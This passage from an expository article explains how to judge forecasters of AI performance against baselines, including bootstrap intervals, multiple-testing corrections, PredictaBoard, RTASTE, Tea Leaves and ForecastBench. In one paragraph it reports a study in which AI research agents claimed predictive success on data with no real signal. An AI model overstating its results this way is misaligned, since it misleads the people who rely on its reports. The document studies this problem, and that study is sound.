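The evaluator keeps the two errors paired because some families are hard for both forecasters. If the evaluator drew families separately for the assessor and the baseline, a draw could match the assessor's errors on security tasks with the baseline's errors on spreadsheets. The interval would then widen to roughly −0.01 to 0.09, which includes zero.

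The bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are as few groups as these six families. A t-interval calculated from the six gains, which allows for the small number, runs from −0.003 to 0.083. The evidence that this assessor beats the baseline is therefore borderline, and testing more spreadsheet tasks would do little to strengthen it.

Żatuchin (2026) faced the same problem in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*. The study predicted which software brands Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would name when a buyer asked for recommendations. Each round had 648 yes-or-no outcomes, but they came from only nine families of questions, asked in three languages, for two countries and three times each. In the first round, forecasts based on the model's earlier answers to each question had a Brier score of 0.060, against 0.113 for forecasts based on how often it had named each brand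 overall. A bootstrap that resampled the nine families gave an interval of 0.025 to 0.086 for the gain, though Żatuchin notes that this method is only approximate with so few groups.

When forecasts are made in sequence, the groups to resample are stretches of time. Because the weather on one day resembles the weather on the next, Price and colleagues resampled blocks of consecutive forecasts, repeating this 10,000 times. In each resample, they kept GenCast's forecasts paired with the European weather centre's and recalculated the base rate for the Brier skill score.

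There is also a formula for the standard error. Hawinkel and colleagues derive it from the sampling variances and covariance of the two average errors:

variance of R² ≈ [Var(MSE) − 2(1 − R²)·Cov(MSE, B) + (1 − R²)²·Var(B)] / B²

Here B is the baseline's average error. The covariance term accounts for pairing by shrinking the standard error when the two errors rise and fall together. The correlation in that term is estimated by the bootstrap or by leaving out one case at a time. The estimate of Var(B) assumes normally distributed outcomes, and both this formula and the bootstrap can fail badly when a few extreme outcomes dominate.

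They tried the method on 62 rapeseed plants, predicting each plant's traits from the activity of 5,000 genes. The score was 0.72 for leaf width (95% interval 0.58 to 0.86), 0.42 for seed count (0.03 to 0.82) and 0.19 for leaf count (−0.30 to 0.67). Even the gap between 0.72 and 0.42 could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Many tests of AI predictors use at most a few dozen independent models or task families, so ranking predictors by skill score alone deserves similar caution.

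Establishing skill takes a larger sample when the event is rare, a few hundred forecasts according to Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino's *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*. A negative score on a short record is also weak evidence against a predictor. An earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's stock-market study, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, showed that a variable with a real and stable relationship to returns is quite likely to do poorly on new data for an extended period.

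### Many predictors and gates fixed in advance

If an evaluator tests 20 useless predictors at the 5% level and their results are independent, the chance that at least one will seem to beat the baseline is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% or less, provided the individual p-values are right. The evaluator can instead pick the best predictor on one set of held-out cases and test only that predictor on a second set.

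Running many tests doesn't always make a result doubtful. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with the European forecasts on 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and GenCast was significantly better in 97.4% of them. If the two had been equally good, about 66 of the combinations (5%) would have shown a significant difference by chance.

Correcting for a search is harder when nobody has counted the attempts, which is a risk when AI agents do the analysis. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated datasets, each with 700 months of stock returns and eight candidate predictors. For each dataset, an agent could build a forecasting model and then had to say whether it would beat the average of past returns. Returns were unpredictable in 110 of the datasets, but the agents still claimed success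 in 16% to 44% of them. A regression test with Holm's correction gave false positives in 8% of the same datasets.

Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they could reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after allowing for every model they had tried. False claims fell to between 0 and 3%, but the agents also missed more of the real predictors. When a predictor explained 1% of the variance, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 59% to 6%. The instruction didn't specify a test, so each agent chose its own way of allowing for the models it had tried.

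An evaluator can limit such choices by deciding in advance which baselines the predictor must beat and on which scores. In the brand study, Żatuchin froze the forecasts and specified the main predictor before collecting each round of answers. To pass, that predictor needed a lower Brier score and a lower log score than each of three baselines: a constant forecast of 0.5, the model's overall past rate of naming brands, and each brand's own past rate. The predictors passed in all four main rounds, the last of them 52 days after the first answers.

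The skill score depends heavily on which of the three baselines is used. In the first round, the constant scored 0.250, the overall rate 0.236 and the brands' own rates 0.113, so the forecasts' score of 0.060 gives skill scores of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.47 respectively. The overall rate was a training mean, taken from the earlier answers, but the rate had barely changed since then, and the test mean would also have scored 0.236. The gate required no minimum margin, so a predictor could in principle have passed by a very small amount, and the paired intervals are needed to rule out luck.

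After the first round, Żatuchin found that about three quarters of the squared error came from brands that the model had named in all its earlier answers to a question or in none. The forecasts had pulled these cases too far towards each brand's average. A new predictor that pulled them less scored 0.026 in the second round, against 0.059 for the old one. The first round couldn't fairly test the new predictor, because its results had suggested the change. The second round doesn't isolate the effect of the change either, because the new predictor also used more answers and more recent ones.

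Żatuchin didn't publicly register the gates for these four rounds, but did so for a separate replication, which also required a Brier score of at most about 0.056. Its forecasts scored 0.028 and beat all three baselines in all nine question families. If gains and losses had been equally likely in each family, the probability of all nine going the same way would have been 2/2⁹, or 0.4%.

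## Do predictors of AI performance beat the mean?

The brand forecasts in the previous section could draw on the model's earlier answers to the same questions, but an assessor usually has to predict success on a question the model has never answered. Most assessors that researchers have compared with the mean do little better than predicting the model's average success rate every time.

### Predicting single answers

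*PredictaBoard* makes this comparison for 41 language models. Its developers collected results for all 41 on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and for 38 of them on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. They converted the text of each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in four ways: with an OpenAI embedding model, with the older Word2Vec and FastText methods, and from short sequences of words. For each language model and each type of embedding, they trained three classifiers, called assessors: two variants of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor. They trained the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part and on BIG-Bench Hard.

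Raw Brier scores would have been misleading because the models differ widely in accuracy. A predictor that always states a model's average accuracy gets a Brier score of about 0.19 for the best model, which answered 75% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, but 0.09 for a model that guesses among ten options.

*PredictaBoard* therefore uses a score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. If c is the model's accuracy on the test questions, then

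Winkler score = average of (baseline's squared error − assessor's squared error) / D

where the baseline states c for every question. D is c² when the assessor's probability is at or below c, and (1 − c)² when it is above c. In other words, D is the squared error that the baseline makes if the assessor has moved in the right direction. An assessor that always states c scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

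On the five tasks from the first section, where c is 0.6, the assessor's Winkler scores are 0.94, 0.44, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.97. They average 0.57, while its Brier skill score is 0.625. The two scores are always equal when c is 0.5, but otherwise either can be higher. For example, a model with 75% accuracy could have two calibrated assessors, one that predicts 0.9 for half the questions and 0.6 for the rest, and another that predicts 0.3 for a tenth of them and 0.8 for the rest. Both have a Brier skill score of 0.12, but their Winkler scores are 0.20 and 0.07. A Winkler score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that an assessor has explained 15% of the variance.

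On the MMLU-Pro test questions, most of the 492 pairs had Winkler scores slightly above or below zero. A few did better, with Winkler scores near 0.15 or an AUROC near 0.7. An assessor that can only sort questions into two rough groups would get about the same results. In the earlier example, where an AI system had a 70% chance of success on half the tasks and 30% on the others, the calibrated assessor has an AUROC of 0.70 and a Winkler score of 0.16. The overconfident assessor, which stated 0.9 and 0.1, has the same AUROC but a Winkler score of zero. Poor calibration may also be why XGBoost got lower Winkler scores than logistic regression.

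For the least accurate models, no assessor scored above zero, and those using the OpenAI embeddings did much worse than those using word sequences. The developers suspect overfitting, which would make sense if these models were mostly guessing. They would then have the same chance of success on every question, and a flexible assessor could only learn noise. For the most accurate models, the assessors using the OpenAI embeddings scored highest.

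Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration. This is partly because a model's average score differs between benchmarks, so an assessor could retain some ability to distinguish easy questions from hard ones and still have a skill score below zero.

The scores can't be used to work out how much better an assessor could do, because *PredictaBoard* records each answer only as right or wrong, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is chance. In one check on the most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, the questions it got wrong when the assessor was confident it would succeed were short and looked easy. Its unexpected successes were on very long questions, many about law or engineering. The assessor seems to have learned which kinds of question are usually hard, which is useful but doesn't account for whatever made the model fail on a question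 that looked easy.

People may not do much better. *PredictaBoard* cites a forecasting game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which players only marginally beat random guessing when predicting GPT-4's performance.

### Rated demands and self-ratings

An assessor might do better if its inputs described what makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, social understanding, several fields of knowledge and how unusual the question is. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each demand, from 0 to 5 or above. The resulting 289,944 ratings are called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The team then trained assessors for 15 language models to predict success from these ratings and a rating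 of how hard the answer is to guess.

The ratings make a prediction easy to explain. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the second demand, 4, is well above its second ability, 2.

Zhou and colleagues judge their assessors by AUROC and calibration error. They report that these assessors predict better than ones that use embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks, where *PredictaBoard*'s assessors struggled. A skill score would also compare them with a forecast that uses only the average. Zhou and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that this figure is little help in predicting which problems it will solve. Predicting 0.798 for every problem gives a Brier score of 0.161, and an assessor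 has to do better than that to be worth using on AIME.

A skill score can't be calculated from AUROC and calibration error alone. Suppose a language model solves only 10% of questions, and a calibrated assessor puts 70% of the solved ones and 30% of the unsolved ones in its "easier" group. The assessor predicts a success probability of about 0.21 for that group and 0.05 for the other. Its AUROC is 0.70 and its calibration error is zero, as in the 70/30 example, but its skill score is 0.06 instead of 0.16.

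Another source of information is the language model itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose models rated their own answers for confidence, effort and other qualities, also measured how much each rating adds to a prediction of failure. They used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the full model) / (log-likelihood of the simpler model)

If the simpler model predicts the base rate for every case, this is the skill score for the log score, calculated from fitted probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead used a simpler model that already includes the confidence rating. Adding the effort rating gave gains of up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones, and adding all six other ratings gave gains of up to 0.17. With about 3,200 answers per model at each difficulty level, gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

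These gains show that effort contains information that confidence lacks, but not how far the two ratings together beat the base rate. Suppose confidence alone gives a log score of 0.60 and adding effort lowers it to 0.52, a gain of 0.13 as a proportion of the original score. The skill of the two ratings against the base-rate forecast would be 0.15 if the base rate is 30%, where that forecast scores 0.61, and 0.25 if the base rate is 50%, where it scores 0.69.

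All of those ratings came after the model had answered. In a separate test on hard tasks, the models could decline a question after reflecting on it. Declining at random would not, on average, change accuracy on the remaining questions, so a model's accuracy when it has to answer everything is the no-information baseline. When the models reflected on confidence, effort and ability together, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 28.2% when it had to answer everything to 41.5% on the questions it chose to answer. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 38.2% to 53.4%, but Gemini 3.0 Flash only from 52.4% to 53.2%. The larger gains suggest that some models can identify questions they are likely to fail, though reflecting first may also have improved their answers.

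### Agents that forecast their own experiments

AI agents can also forecast the results of research. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper. For each experiment, it named a statistic and a threshold and gave the probability that the result would pass. Other agents ran the experiments, and 412 of the 415 produced a result.

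The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. The baseline, which used the pass rate on the other six papers, scored 0.240, so the agents' skill score is 0.20. Each model also forecast all the experiments as an outside judge, seeing only the paper and their descriptions. The average of the six judges' probabilities scored 0.179, for a skill score of 0.25.

About 37% of the experiments passed. Someone who knew that figure in advance and forecast it for every experiment would have scored 0.233. Against that baseline, the two skill scores fall to 0.18 and 0.23. Pass rates varied between models because some set stricter thresholds. The table compares the forecasts with each model's own pass rate.

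| Model that proposed the experiments | Pass rate | Baseline's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Agent's skill | Skill of the judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.251 | −0.22 | 0.09 |
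| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GPT-6 Astra's Brier score is far lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, but most of the difference comes from Astra's low pass rate, and their skill scores are fairly close. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts were less accurate than always predicting its own average pass rate, while the judges had some skill on the same experiments. Each row covers at most 70 experiments on seven papers, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Averaged over all six models, the agents' error is 12% lower than the error from always predicting each model's own pass rate, and the judges' error is 18% lower. Part of the overall skill therefore came from recognising which models' experiments tend to pass.

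The descriptions showed forecasters how strict each test was. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is harder than getting only the estimate past it. Among the experiments that auditors judged sound, 28 of 125 with this stricter test passed, compared with 96 of 213 with a plain threshold. A forecaster who knew only these two pass rates would have had a skill score of about 0.05, so the forecasts must also contain other information.

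The agents had read the literature and the paper's code before proposing their experiments, but their forecasts were hardly better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read neither. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Beating the base rate therefore doesn't show that the agents' research helped them. It seems that any capable reader of the descriptions could have known as much about the likely results.

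### Predicting whole benchmarks

Predictions of average scores look far more successful. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, the larger benchmark that BIG-Bench Hard is drawn from. Each result was the score of one of 51 models on one of 313 tasks, with up to five worked examples in the prompt. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the model's family and size, the task and the number of examples. On randomly chosen results held out from training, it explained more than 95% of the variance, with a typical error below 5 percentage points.

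Ye and colleagues calculated R² as a skill score against the mean of the test results. That mean covers every model and task, so a predictor can score well by learning which tasks are easy and which are hard. They also tested a forecast that adds a model effect and a task effect to the overall average, and the neural network beat it by a wide margin. But a random split also makes prediction easier, because when the predictor has to estimate a model's score on a task with two examples, the training data might include that model's scores on the same task with one and three.

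In a harder test, Ye and colleagues held out every result for certain combinations of model families and tasks, which imitates running a new family on a few tasks and predicting the rest. R² fell to 86%. The training data still included the new family's results on other tasks and other families' results on the held-out tasks. The predictor often overestimated scores, sometimes forecasting sudden jumps in ability that didn't happen, and larger models were harder to predict. The data cover six families from the era of GPT-3 and PaLM, and Ye and colleagues warn that their main results are about filling gaps between known results, not predicting larger models.

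Later work often reports errors without a mean baseline. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) reports "near zero" mean squared error when predicting held-out models' scores from a few datasets. The scores run from 0 to 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, always predicting the mean gives a mean squared error of 0.01, which many people would also call near zero. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares methods by mean absolute error, for which the matching baseline would be to always predict the median score.

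*SimBA* held out a random 20% of models, so most of the held-out models probably had close relatives in the training data. Randomly chosen datasets also did well. For MMLU, one carefully chosen dataset reproduced the models' relative standing on the full benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.95. Random selection needed 2.3 datasets on average to reach the same level.

### Stronger models than any seen before

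To save money, a developer can estimate a new model's full score by running it on a small sample of questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks. The methods use older models' results to choose informative questions or to predict the answers to the questions left out. A simple alternative, picking questions at random and using regression to predict the rest, outperformed most of them.

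An even simpler baseline is the new model's average on the random sample. This is also a mean, but it is much harder to beat than the average score of earlier models. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a new model's true score is 70%. With 100 random questions, the standard error of its sample average is 4.6 points, so the expected squared error is 21, compared with a variance of 225 across models. The sample average therefore has a skill score of about 0.91 against the mean of all the models, and a complicated method with an R² of 0.91 would be no more accurate.

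Few of the methods beat the sample average when the new models were stronger than those in the training data. The methods rely on new models resembling old ones. If older models that solved certain questions also tended to solve certain others, a method can use a new model's results on the first set to predict its results on the second, but a stronger model may not follow the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that did consistently beat the sample average, even on stronger models. It adapts augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). With a random sample, the basic idea is to predict the result on every question, then correct the average prediction by the average error on the sampled questions. For example, if a regression predicts 60% on the whole benchmark and 62% on the sample, but the new model gets 75% of the sample right, the corrected estimate is 60 + (75 −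 62) = 73%. The correction removes the bias that comes from training on weaker models, and the regression still helps by adjusting for a sample that was slightly easier than the benchmark. The gains were modest and still depended on how similar the models were.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found a similar result with a stricter split. The methods learned from models in the bottom 50% or 70% of the ranking and were tested only on the top 30%. The random sample's average beat every method except AIPW on all four measures of accuracy, and its confidence intervals overlapped AIPW's on all four.

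*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) points out that random subsets often work well but are unstable, so the sample average can be far from the true score. In the example with 100 questions, it would be wrong by 9 points or more in about one sample in 20, which could easily reverse the ranking of two models.

### Single answers and averages

The same knowledge can produce a high score for predicting benchmark scores and a low one for predicting single answers, so an R² of 95% on the first task and a Winkler score of 0.15 on the second don't necessarily come from predictors of very different quality. Suppose a predictor knows each model's true accuracy but nothing about individual questions. The models average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and every question is equally hard. If each model answers 1,000 questions, the predictor explains 99% of the variance in their benchmark scores,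 because luck on single questions almost cancels out. If it predicts single answers pooled across all the models, its skill score is 0.0225/0.25 = 0.09.

A perfect forecast of a model's benchmark score has exactly zero skill at predicting that model's individual answers, because the baseline is the model's accuracy. It would therefore get no credit on *PredictaBoard*. Before handing over a particular task, a user needs to know whether the AI system will fail at it, and success at predicting averages is not evidence that anyone can predict this.

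But modest skill on single tasks can improve a forecast of an average when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the assessor in the 70/30 example is given a new benchmark where 80% of the tasks are the easier kind. The old average still predicts 50%, but the assessor's probabilities average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, which is correct if the system's chances on each kind of task haven't changed. This works only if the assessor stays calibrated on the new benchmark, and *PredictaBoard*'s assessors lost most in calibration when they moved from MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard.

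## When is the mean too weak a baseline?

An assessor can beat the overall mean just by recognising which group a task comes from, which gave a skill score of 0.16 in the 70/30 example. This score rises as the groups' success rates diverge. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. An assessor that predicts only each group's success rate has a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for the overall mean, so its skill score is 0.64 across the whole test, even though it is zero within each group.

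Pooling the groups also inflates AUROC. It is 0.5 within each group, because every task in a group gets the same probability, but 0.90 when the two groups are combined.

### Skill from local climate

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) found this problem in weather forecasting. Hamill had earlier evaluated wind forecasts made five days ahead, and their discrimination looked much better than experience suggested it should be.

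To explain such results, they imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary randomly around α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to predict is a temperature above zero. The forecasts are random draws from each island's climate, so they contain no information about a particular day's weather. In simulations of 40,000 days, the Brier skill score still rose as α increased. If the forecaster states each island's exact probability, the score is (2Φ(α) − 1)², where Φ(α) is the chance of a temperature above zero on the warmer island. At α = 1.28 that chance is 90% and the score is 0.64, as in the example with tasks. At α = 2 the score is 0.91.

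The effect can be large with real forecasts. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras evaluate rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts on which random forecasts should get zero. The score averaged 0.28 across individual locations but was 0.42 when calculated from all the locations combined. Hamill and Juras's conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, calls this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

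Hamill and Juras accept that people can calculate the pooled score using a broader definition of climate, but argue that this leads to false conclusions because the local climate acts as a hidden variable. Pooling also makes real improvements harder to see. If a better assessor removes 20% of the error within each group of tasks, its Brier score is 0.072. The skill score within the groups rises from 0 to 0.20, but the pooled skill score rises only from 0.64 to 0.71.

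The pooled score is the right one to use if you would otherwise assume 50% for every task. But a developer nearly always knows which benchmark a task comes from and can look up that benchmark's average, so an assessor should have to beat that average.

Hamill and Juras give two ways to do this. An evaluator can keep a single ratio but calculate the baseline's error from each group's own average, or calculate a skill score for each group and average the scores. The results can differ a lot. In their example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of heavy rain at two locations, and neither gets any. The skill score is 0 at the first location, where the base rate is 5%, and 0.96 at the second, where the base rate is 25%. The average is 0.48, but the single ratio gives 0.92 because the baseline's error is 25 times larger at the second location, which therefore has much more weight. Averaging the scores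 suits an evaluator who cares equally about every group, provided the groups are large. In small groups, a few bad scores can distort the average, as they did when Hawinkel and colleagues averaged over folds, so the single ratio is safer.

The baseline also gains more in small groups from using averages of the same outcomes it is scored on. With five tasks per group, a forecaster who knew the true success rate would have a skill score of about −0.25 against a baseline that predicts the observed rate. With one task per group, the baseline would predict every outcome perfectly. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the group averages from earlier data.

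### Changing the baseline

A group average is one example of a better reference than the mean. If a predictor f, a reference r and the mean have average errors E_f, E_r and E_m on the same cases, then

E_f/E_m = (E_f/E_r) × (E_r/E_m)

Each ratio is one minus a skill score, which gives a rule for changing baselines:

1 − S(f vs mean) = (1 − S(f vs r)) × (1 − S(r vs mean))

Solving for the score against the better reference gives

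S(f vs r) = (S(f vs mean) − S(r vs mean)) / (1 − S(r vs mean))

| Reference's score against the mean | Predictor's score against the mean | Predictor's score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

On the tasks with success rates of 90% and 10%, a predictor that scores 0.60 against the mean does worse than predicting each group's average, though that score would look good in most studies. Even a predictor that scores 0.90 can have twice the error of a simple reference.

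The rule can also recover an unreported score. Siegert's temperature forecasts scored about 0.36 against all years and 0.23 against the previous summer, so forecasts based on the previous summer must have scored about 1 − 0.64/0.77 = 0.17 against all years. The calculation works only if all the scores use the same cases and the same measure of error, and it fails for an ordinary average of separate skill scores.

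### Repeating the last value

When the cases form a sequence, the obvious reference is the last-value baseline, which predicts no change. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls this baseline persistence and lists it, along with random chance and the long-term average, as a usual reference for weather forecasts.

Whether it beats the mean depends on how closely neighbouring values resemble each other. If a series has a stable mean and variance σ², and neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ, then repeating the last value has a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ). Its skill score against the mean is

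S(last value vs mean) = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

so it beats the mean when the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9 it scores 0.80.

The mean is an even weaker baseline when there is a trend. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 5 points every quarter, from 20% to 55% over eight quarters. The variance around the mean is 131, but the squared error of repeating the previous quarter's score is always 25. Someone who always predicts no progress gets a skill score of 0.81 against the mean, even though progress is the only thing worth predicting here. Similarly, a forecast of how often a new model will misbehave should have to beat the rate from the last period.

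*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* uses the last-value baseline to test forecasts of training runs. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real runs: 150 from pretraining (training a language model on large amounts of text), 150 from fine-tuning on narrower data, 150 from reinforcement learning, and 232 uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, which shows either the loss (the model's training error) or the reward. It also sees the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points.

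Losses and rewards have different units, so the benchmark's developers couldn't simply average the errors. For each run, they divided the forecaster's mean absolute error by that of the last value. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios:

skill score = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

where q₁ to qₙ are the ratios for n runs. They did this separately for each stage and source of runs, then took the geometric mean of the results, so that a source with many runs didn't dominate.

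In the paper's example, a forecaster has errors of 0.05 and 0.30 on two runs, while the last-value baseline has an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios of the forecaster's error to the baseline's are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is 0.61, and the skill score is 0.39. Dividing the total errors would have given 1 − 0.35/0.40 = 0.125. With geometric averaging, halving the error on one run offsets doubling it on another, whereas the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the forecaster look worse than the baseline. But one nearly perfect forecast can hide a terrible one, since ratios of 0.01 and 10 give a skill score of 0.68. A score of 0.66 on Tea Leaves therefore describes a typical proportional improvement, not the share of the total error that the forecaster removed.

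In 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs, the curve never moved after the first 20%. Predicting the last observed value gave zero error on these runs, so calculating the ratio would have required dividing by zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny constant would have made the ratio depend on the constant. For example, a forecast error of 0.01 gives a ratio of 10 if the constant is 0.001, and 10,000 if it is 0.000001. The developers dropped these runs for every forecaster. This was probably the best option, but it helps forecasters that tend to predict change, because no forecaster could have beaten the baseline on these runs.

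| Forecaster | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN, the best curve fitter in the main comparison, is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves. Its input is only the numbers, with no information about the experiment. The rule for changing baselines also works for geometric means, so the language models' skill against LC-PFN can be estimated from the table. The best language model's skill is about 0.1 (1 − 0.34/0.38) on pretraining and fine-tuning, and about 0.34 (1 − 0.57/0.87) on reinforcement learning.

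The smooth loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning are easy to extend, and a score of 0.66 there is mostly due to the last value being a poor forecast of a falling curve. On the 282 runs where all the main methods gave valid answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's skill score was only 0.036 higher than LC-PFN's, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.08. The advantage over LC-PFN is much clearer on reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5's skill score was 0.29 higher, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.41.

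The last value was hard to beat on the noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 on pretraining and fine-tuning but −0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept forecasting improvements that didn't happen. However, noise can also weaken the last-value baseline, because if a curve only fluctuates around a fixed level, repeating the last value has twice the squared error of predicting that level. In 54 of the reinforcement-learning runs, the baseline was a single logged point instead of an average over a stretch of training, so a forecaster might have gained some skill there by averaging recent points.

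Tea Leaves also shows how much group membership can contribute to a score. Researchers often train many versions of a model in a "sweep" that varies one or two settings. With access to other runs from the same sweep, a simple method that looked up the most similar past curves scored 0.85 on pretraining and fine-tuning, well above any language model. Without those runs, it scored 0.57.

In another test, on AI agents doing research, a stronger baseline removed the language models' advantage. Each curve showed the best result an agent had found so far. For a single agent's run, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat a forecast that repeated the last value seen. When they saw the first 20% of every run on a task and predicted the median final result, they scored 0.33 and 0.34, but a statistical formula based on ranking the runs also scored 0.33. The language models were still better at ranking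 the tasks by how much improvement remained. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. This ranking could help someone decide where to use computing time.

### A market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and people forecast world events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the current price or crowd forecast is already a good estimate of the probability. On the tournament leaderboard, forecasters see this estimate before they answer, so they can do well by copying it.

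Some language models copy the market prices they are shown. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They point out that copying isn't the best strategy, because the prices are usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

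In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) measured how many forecasters added information to the market price. The analysis covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on the day forecasts are due, but the entries were given an older price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so copying the older price exactly would give a skill score of −0.10 against the newer one. Some of the 442 entries that Dominus describes as worse than the price they were given may therefore have done no worse than that price. Dominus also compared published leaderboard scores with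 the score for copying the older price, and 204 of 273 entries did no better than copying. That comparison has no significance test, but it supports the main conclusion that most entries added nothing.

Bastani and colleagues confirm how old the prices are and that the market's Brier score is used to adjust for difficulty, but their article predates Dominus's analysis and has no comparable count. According to Dominus, the institute reported in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The two results are compatible because an AI system can match superforecasters even if neither clearly beats the market.

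Two entries came close to showing a clear advantage over the market. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, against 0.100 for the market, which is a skill score of 0.17. An AI system called Cassi had a slightly larger average advantage. Their uncorrected p-values were 0.017 and 0.004, respectively. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had named because it ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

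ForecastBench also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Its published index is 100 × (1 − √error), so the results can be converted back into approximate Brier scores.

| Forecast | Approximate Brier score | Skill against always stating 50% | Skill against the shown price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without the price | 0.235 | 0.06 | −1.78 |
| Models with the price | 0.102 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
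| The shown price, copied | 0.085 | 0.66 | 0 |

When the models were given the price, their skill against a constant forecast rose from 0.06 to 0.59. Their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself, so the 0.59 alone is not evidence that they were good forecasters.

A forecaster can be worse than the price and still add information to it. Suppose someone combines the two, giving the forecaster a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w. The combined forecast has a Brier score of

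w²E_f + (1 − w)²E_p + 2w(1 − w)C

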